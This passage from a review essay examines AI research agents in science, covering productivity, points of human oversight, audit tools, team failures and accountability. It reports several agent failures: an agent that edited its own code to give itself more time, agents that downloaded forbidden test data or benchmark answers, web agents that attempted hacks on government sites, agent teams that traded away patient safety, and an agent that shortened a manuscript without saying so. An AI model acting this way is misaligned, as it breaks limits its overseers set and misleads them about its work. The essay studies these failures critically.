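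The agent society offers more direct evidence of one way they might. In controlled trials, showing agents one another's scores made them crowd around an early leader instead of exploring. Their citations also formed chains of work no longer than chance would produce. Crowding has short-term benefits, since sharing results sped up the workers in *The Agentic Scientist*, but it leaves other approaches untried. A laboratory could limit crowding by hiding the scores from some agents or assigning them different questions. However, people chose the topics for all 35 laboratories, so the popularity of continual learning may reflect their interests as much as the agents' habits.

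### Why activity is not discovery

AI companies can easily count agent hours, lines of code and experiments. All of these can grow much faster than the number of discoveries, because research also includes work that the agents have not sped up. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If coding takes up half of a project and agents make it eight times faster, the whole project runs 1.78 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double its speed. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck and people spend their time on whatever advances the research most, faster coding can raise even the total output of code by only a limited amount. A much larger rise may mean that people are producing code for less valuable purposes because it now takes little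 effort.

Estimates differ on how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes Anthropic's estimate to be about 40 times, and suggests that about five times would be enough. Neither figure comes from the formula above, but the formula helps explain why they differ so much. Doubling the pace requires a speed-up of 40 times if f is 0.51, but only five times if f is 0.63. A small disagreement about how much of the work depends on people's labour rather than computing power can therefore lead to a very large disagreement about what the productivity figures mean.

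Counts of activity can also hide changes in what the activity is for. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing assigned to reinforcement-learning work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within a week, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing to other models, so the total barely changed. OpenAI warns that code and experiment counts are easy to collect and hard to interpret. Its experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, for example, but its computing supply had also grown.

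More output can even add to the work that remains. Torres describes a project in which mathematicians are trying to extract a readable proof from a computer-checked certificate that nobody yet understands. The result is correct, but mathematicians can't build on its ideas until someone works out what they are.

At Anthropic, people's attention has become the scarce resource. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. The study followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgment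 and autonomy than on technical expertise.

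## Oversight and the part left to people

People can't read everything their agents produce, so it matters which parts they check. Seeing the plan lets a scientist change the experiment instead of only rejecting the finished paper. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 research systems by when people mainly give feedback. In seven of them, including Kosmos and the second version of The AI Scientist, people comment on the finished product. In four they comment between stages, in four they help shape the plan, and in four they can give input while the agents are working.

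### Five points where a person can change the result

1. The goal. Someone has to write the task, the evaluation programs and the rubrics. *The Agentic Scientist* calls these the research contract and warns that agents may exploit whatever it leaves out. The first version of The AI Scientist, for example, edited its own code to give itself more time.
2. The choice of hypothesis. In the economics pipeline by Zhu and Wang, a person picks which question to pursue and later decides whether the manuscript deserves more work.
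3. Approval of costly or dangerous steps. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes a simulation project in which the agent needed a researcher's permission to start production runs or to change definitions the project had frozen.
4. Interpretation. In the same project, the researcher judged whether the agent's proposed control tests made physical sense.
5. Responsibility for the claim. The researcher also answered for the final scientific conclusions.

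People may step in only a few times in a long project. *MatHarness* (2026), a system for computational materials science, reports a case study in which human input consisted of one initial objective and three local corrections, all technical. The corrections sent calculations to suitable hardware, stopped the agent from shutting down jobs on shared processors, and fixed a fault that kept restarting a run.

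A small scientific intervention can matter more. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent that designed neural networks stopped making progress, and a person told it to try new structures instead of tuning settings. The agent studying detectors in the shadow evaluations might have benefited from similar advice.

People would not have to watch an agent that could detect when it needed help. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that decides after each cycle whether to continue or pause. It is meant to pause when the question is ambiguous, when the next steps lead in incompatible directions, or when more work would add little.

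Agents may not recognise such moments. Emami and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-5-mini a tool for asking the user questions and encouraged it to use the tool. It asked one question across ten complete research tasks. When they made it ask before every action, it asked 92, and its average score was 0.24, compared with 0.39 without the tool. The only reply it got was an automatic message telling it to continue, so the drop shows that interruptions can lower scores, but the experiment didn't test whether good answers would raise them.

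Regular inspections avoid this problem because they don't depend on the agent realising that something has gone wrong. At the highest level of autonomy in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, the agent works for hours or days while a person periodically reads its report and adjusts the plan.

### Comparing autonomous and co-pilot mode

*Agent Laboratory* made an early comparison of human and automated reviewers in January 2025. Ten doctoral students reviewed 15 papers that the system had written in autonomous mode and gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 10, while the automated reviewers gave 6.1. Accepted NeurIPS papers averaged about 5.9, so a researcher who trusted the automated score would have thought the system's typical paper was good enough for the conference. The automated reviewers were too generous on every criterion,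 including clarity, which they rated 3.6 out of 4 while the students rated it 2.4.

When researchers guided the system in co-pilot mode, outside reviewers gave the papers 4.38 out of 10. Their guidance raised the score for technical quality by 0.75 on a four-point scale but barely changed the scores for significance and contribution.

The co-pilots were less satisfied, rating the experiments 2.38 out of 5, while the doctoral students had given 3.2 to autonomous papers written with the same model. Co-pilots said they had trouble getting the agents to do exactly what they had in mind. An outside reader doesn't know what the researcher wanted, which could explain much of the difference. All these comparisons are rough, because the co-pilots' average ratings fall on quarter points, as they would if only four people took part.

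In a larger experiment, *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount and timing of human input. It ran a 23-stage pipeline on ten machine-learning topics in seven modes and counted a score of at least 5 out of 10 as an acceptance.

| When guidance arrived | Stages with guidance | Valid papers | Average score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Before the experiments | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
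| After the experiments | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| At three fixed gates | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Before and after the experiments (co-pilot mode) | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| At the boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| At every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Early and late guidance solved different problems. On one topic, early guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60, few enough for the system to run. Late guidance kept the conclusions from going beyond the evidence, but it couldn't make up for evidence the experiments hadn't produced.

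For another topic, the system compared ways of testing a model on small datasets. In autonomous mode, all eight methods had exactly zero error in their estimates, and the system wrote a paper anyway. Its number checker passed the paper because the zeros were real measurements. In co-pilot mode, the guidance was to check that the methods gave different results, and the new paper contained a usable comparison.

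However, Liu and colleagues used scripted guidance instead of live researchers, so the experiment can't show whether a busy scientist would have spotted the same problems. In the case of the zeros, the score came from the pipeline's own final quality check, not from an independent reviewer. The paper's text and table also give different counts of the interventions each mode received.

The result for guidance at every stage is especially hard to explain. Liu and colleagues say each mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered, so the every-stage mode should have had everything co-pilot mode had. The additional steps were mostly simple approvals, which the researchers think added noise. They didn't test this, and with only ten topics, chance could account for some of the gap. Their results are better evidence for well-placed advice than for a particular number of checkpoints.

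Queen and colleagues used a real scientist and an objective score in their comparison, and found a much smaller benefit from steering. They measured how well the system's rankings of protein mutations matched laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. The version steered by the scientist scored 0.551 and the autonomous one 0.531. Steering helped on 134 of the 217 sets of measurements, too many to be chance, but they ran each version only once, and another pair of runs might differ. An ordinary coding agent running in a loop scored 0.530. When a task has a clear score, agents can apparently achieve most of the same performance without a scientist, which fits their success on the Research Entrance Exam.

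### When no agent checks the whole

A team of agents can fail even if each member does its assigned part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

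No program could meet both the safety and cost targets. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated 27 of those 28 and no one else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

In a sepsis detection task, teams of one manager and eight coders gave up much more safety than single agents did. The teams' share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, but the gap was about five points or less with two less capable models. The pattern did not hold in a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's safety alone or in one team therefore does not reliably predict its safety in another team.

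Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model label the transcripts to find out what had changed. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the complete program, less likely to discover that it harmed patients, and less likely to try to fix the harm once they knew about it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in that task, and for less of the gap in the news task. The researchers call the problem diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to leave a problem to others in their group.

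Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable remedy. The specification alone helped less. It did not lead to more testing, and the researchers infer that it made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program.

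None of the tasks was scientific research, and all the models came from Anthropic. But many research pipelines divide work among agents in a similar way. In these pipelines, the equivalent of a safety lead would be an agent or person who reruns the analysis from raw data to conclusion and has the authority to correct any stage. Asking each agent to check its own part leaves the same gap Srinivasan and colleagues found.

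### Approving work that nobody can follow

Human oversight does little good if the person in charge can't follow the work. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) warns that complex systems produce records of reasoning and tool use too long for people to review. To test how much this matters, Queen and colleagues took a paper about one of their system's projects, inserted errors that misrepresented the code or logs, and gave eight people an hour to find them.

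Four people had the paper and the code. They reported 21 supposed problems, but only one matched an inserted error, an average of 0.25 per person. Another four people also had the saved research record and an audit agent that could search it and answer questions. They reported 33, of which 14 matched inserted errors, an average of 3.5 per person. Some of the unmatched reports may have described real faults in the original paper.

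Each group had only four people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The study also can't separate the effect of the audit agent from that of the fuller record. A second experiment suggests the record is essential. An AI auditor that could search the project's record identified deliberately altered claims almost perfectly, scoring 0.965 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. It scored 0.268 when it had only the report.

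The audit agent made mistakes too. In one session it flagged a numerical error, then withdrew the claim after a participant pointed to evidence in a figure. Someone who couldn't interpret the figure might have accepted the mistaken claim. Audit agents can help an expert search a large project, but they don't replace the expert.

Heavy use of agents could also make such experts harder to find. Emami and colleagues cite a study in which people who depended on AI coding assistants understood the underlying concepts less well. They worry most about junior researchers, who learn by doing the work that agents now take over.

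Some systems may encourage careless approval. Liu and colleagues' pipeline has a feature that uses the researcher's past decisions to learn when to pause for approval. It pauses less often at stages where the researcher usually approves the work. This saves time if the researcher checks the work carefully, but the pipeline will also pause less often for a researcher who clicks "approve" without reading.

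### What scientists say about trust

Many scientists already use AI for technical work. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) analyses a 2025 survey of 868 researchers who program. At least 61% had used generative AI in research programming, as 527 described a specific example. Anyone could share the survey link, so the respondents may not represent scientists in general.

Researchers can use AI without trusting it. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 15 researchers described their thinking as they worked with AI. Eleven found they had to keep checking the results to re-establish trust. Some used AI only for low-stakes tasks, and some found its output too generic even when it was accurate.

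*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) surveyed the scientists who had written a climate report with an AI assistant. 69% trusted the assistant partly and 31% not at all, yet all thought it had made the work at least twice as fast. When asked whether the AI's first draft had anchored their thinking, 31% agreed, 23% disagreed and the rest were neutral. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 13. The scientists did much more than approve a draft, since they wrote most of the final report's content themselves.

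A much larger survey gives its main finding in its title, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026). An assistant that rarely objects is a poor safeguard against a scientist's own bad ideas. The surveys suggest that scientists are wary, but wariness doesn't guarantee they will catch errors. In Queen and colleagues' study, the four people who had only the paper and code knew they were looking for errors and still missed nearly all of them.

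### Agents that overstep while gathering data

An agent may also do harm before there is any result to check. The Transluce report *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined traces of agent activity in a public web archive and a web-scanning service. Transluce is a research organisation that investigates AI behaviour.

On one day in June 2026, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, apparently to look up school statistics. They also made a crude attempt at hacking, which failed. The requests matched a question about school counsellors and bullying from a Google test of web-search agents, so the agents seem to have had an ordinary search task, and nobody appears to have asked them to attack anything.

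Agents looking for Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911 also tried to hack the national archives' website, but failed. On other US government sites, agents used aggressive methods short of hacking and sometimes broke the sites' rules.

Cable and colleagues found no case of agents obtaining non-public information, and the Department of Education said it had seen no effect on its services. The investigators worked from records of web requests and couldn't see the agents' instructions or reasoning. They had attributed similar earlier activity to OpenAI, but they don't confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to it.

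Research agents have overstepped in less dramatic ways. In an early autonomous run on protein mutations, Queen and colleagues' system downloaded the test data, which its instructions forbade. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round. The researchers restored the project to an earlier state, blocked certain web addresses, isolated the system's files and reran the later rounds. They also excluded Kosmos from the comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet, and the resulting score would have looked like scientific skill.

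These cases suggest that developers should enforce limits in software rather than rely on instructions alone. Liu and colleagues' pipeline turns off network access while experiments run, so the code can't download ready-made results. That protection doesn't cover the earlier stages, when agents need the web to find papers and data. Capping requests to each website and requiring agents to stop when a site refuses access would address the government cases more directly.

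### Dangerous biology and chemistry

Most checks on research agents test whether a result is correct, but in work on dangerous pathogens or toxic chemicals, a correct result may do the most harm. Emami and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST sees AI as increasing the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They recommend testing systems with simulated attacks, monitoring their use and keeping records of where results came from. Their paper doesn't test whether these measures would stop a determined user.

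Safeguards built for ordinary research don't fill this gap. Liu and colleagues run generated code in an isolated environment, ban risky commands and check reported numbers. These measures protect the computer and the scientific record, but a harmful project could pass all of them.

Dividing a project among agents makes misuse harder to recognise, because each agent may see only a harmless-looking part. Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers combined individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither could reliably do alone. Safeguards therefore have to cover the whole project as well as each request.

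An experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues offers limited evidence that this can help. Teams of agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with activities such as predatory lending or evading sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than those of a single agent. Adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the scores above the single agent's. But a language model did the scoring. Business proposals are also very different from laboratory protocols, so the same remedy may not work for biology or chemistry.

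A user who sets a dangerous goal will also approve dangerous steps, so human approval is a useful safeguard only if someone independent of the user can refuse. When agents hand experiments to people, the laboratory staff have a chance to refuse. A laboratory that replaces those staff with robots needs another check at the same stage.

### Who answers for a paper

Most scientific journals don't accept an AI system as an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work. Agents4Science was a deliberate exception. Liu and colleagues recommend that people disclose their use of autonomous tools and remain responsible for choosing the problem, interpreting the results, making the final claims and deciding whether to submit.

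A paper can carry a human's name without anyone having checked it. Emami and colleagues cite a review that found 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. They also cite a study in which experts found noticeable plagiarism in 36% of papers generated by language models and AI scientist systems. Agents can reuse an idea in new words, so an author who runs only a text-matching program may miss the copying. Emami and colleagues add that legal responsibility for harm caused by AI is still changing.

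Disclosure is more useful when it covers what the agents did and how people checked it. For example, *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study using a game and a simulated conveyor belt, names the models and reports that they proposed and criticised experiments, wrote and ran the code, and drafted analyses. The researchers registered each experiment in advance, tested each analysis program on cases with known outcomes, and used software to check every reported number against the logs.

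The paper also reports two errors that these checks caught. One statistic had included decisions it should have left out, and an agent had shortened the manuscript without reporting it. These details are much more informative than a statement that the authors used AI and reviewed its output. *MatHarness* goes further by storing human decisions in the same record as the agents' actions, so a reader can see who made a choice that later turned out to be wrong.

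### A permanent role or a temporary stage

Many researchers, including Guo and colleagues, expect people to keep the central role. Westlake University's *Human–AI Co‑Evolution and Agentic Research* describes the aim as "empowerment, not replacement", with people setting goals and making the key decisions. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey that sorts systems into five levels of autonomy, finds that human-led and human-verified work dominates today. It adds that more autonomy isn't necessarily more desirable.

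The best argument for a permanent human role is that choosing a question involves values as well as skill. *Research with AI Agents* argues that formal criteria can't fully capture how much a question matters to patients, a scientific field or society. An agent may predict which of two projects will produce more papers, but that prediction doesn't settle whether a rare disease deserves funding more than a common one.

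Those who see the human role as temporary can accept this and still ask why people should choose each hypothesis. A funding body already sets broad priorities and leaves the details to scientists, and it could do the same with agents. They can also point out that much of the useful human input so far has corrected faults that a better agent might avoid, such as eight methods with identical results or a search stuck on small changes. Anthropic's tests suggest that models are getting better at choosing the next step. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's experience, human involvement mostly made the agents stop and wait.

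Emami and colleagues offer a simple way to think about the trade-off:

U = CA − CD

U is the benefit of working together. CA is how much better the team does than its best member would alone, and CD is the burden of collaborating, including the time people spend reading and replying. If agents improve and the scientist adds less, CA shrinks while CD may stay the same. Emami and colleagues, who favour collaboration, acknowledge that its burden is likely to outweigh its benefits when software can verify the results. They also note that teams of people and AI seldom outperform the better of the two working alone, though they think this may be partly due to how researchers build and test the teams.

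They expect people to add more on long, open-ended projects, where somebody has to judge an argument or an incomplete set of observations. In one of their examples, a physicist used GPT-5 to model how a fusion reaction spreads through fuel. GPT-5 turned the idea into equations and code, but the physicist had to adjust the physical assumptions and reject rough approximations that it had substituted for full calculations without notice. A stronger model might not need those corrections, but removing the physicist would be risky until it is shown to manage similar work without them.

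Responsibility doesn't depend only on who is more capable. If an agent proposes a treatment that harms patients, those patients need a person or institution that can explain the decision, compensate them and change the procedure. Supporters of full automation can reply that institutions already answer for complex machines that no single employee understands. An AI lab could reasonably follow that model, but the institution would still need people with the authority to stop the work and enough independent evidence to know when they should.

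Better agents could therefore take over much of the work of choosing hypotheses, giving routine approvals and even interpreting results, if tests show that they do it reliably. People would still have to decide whose goals the laboratory should serve and who should pay when it causes harm, because testing can't settle those questions.
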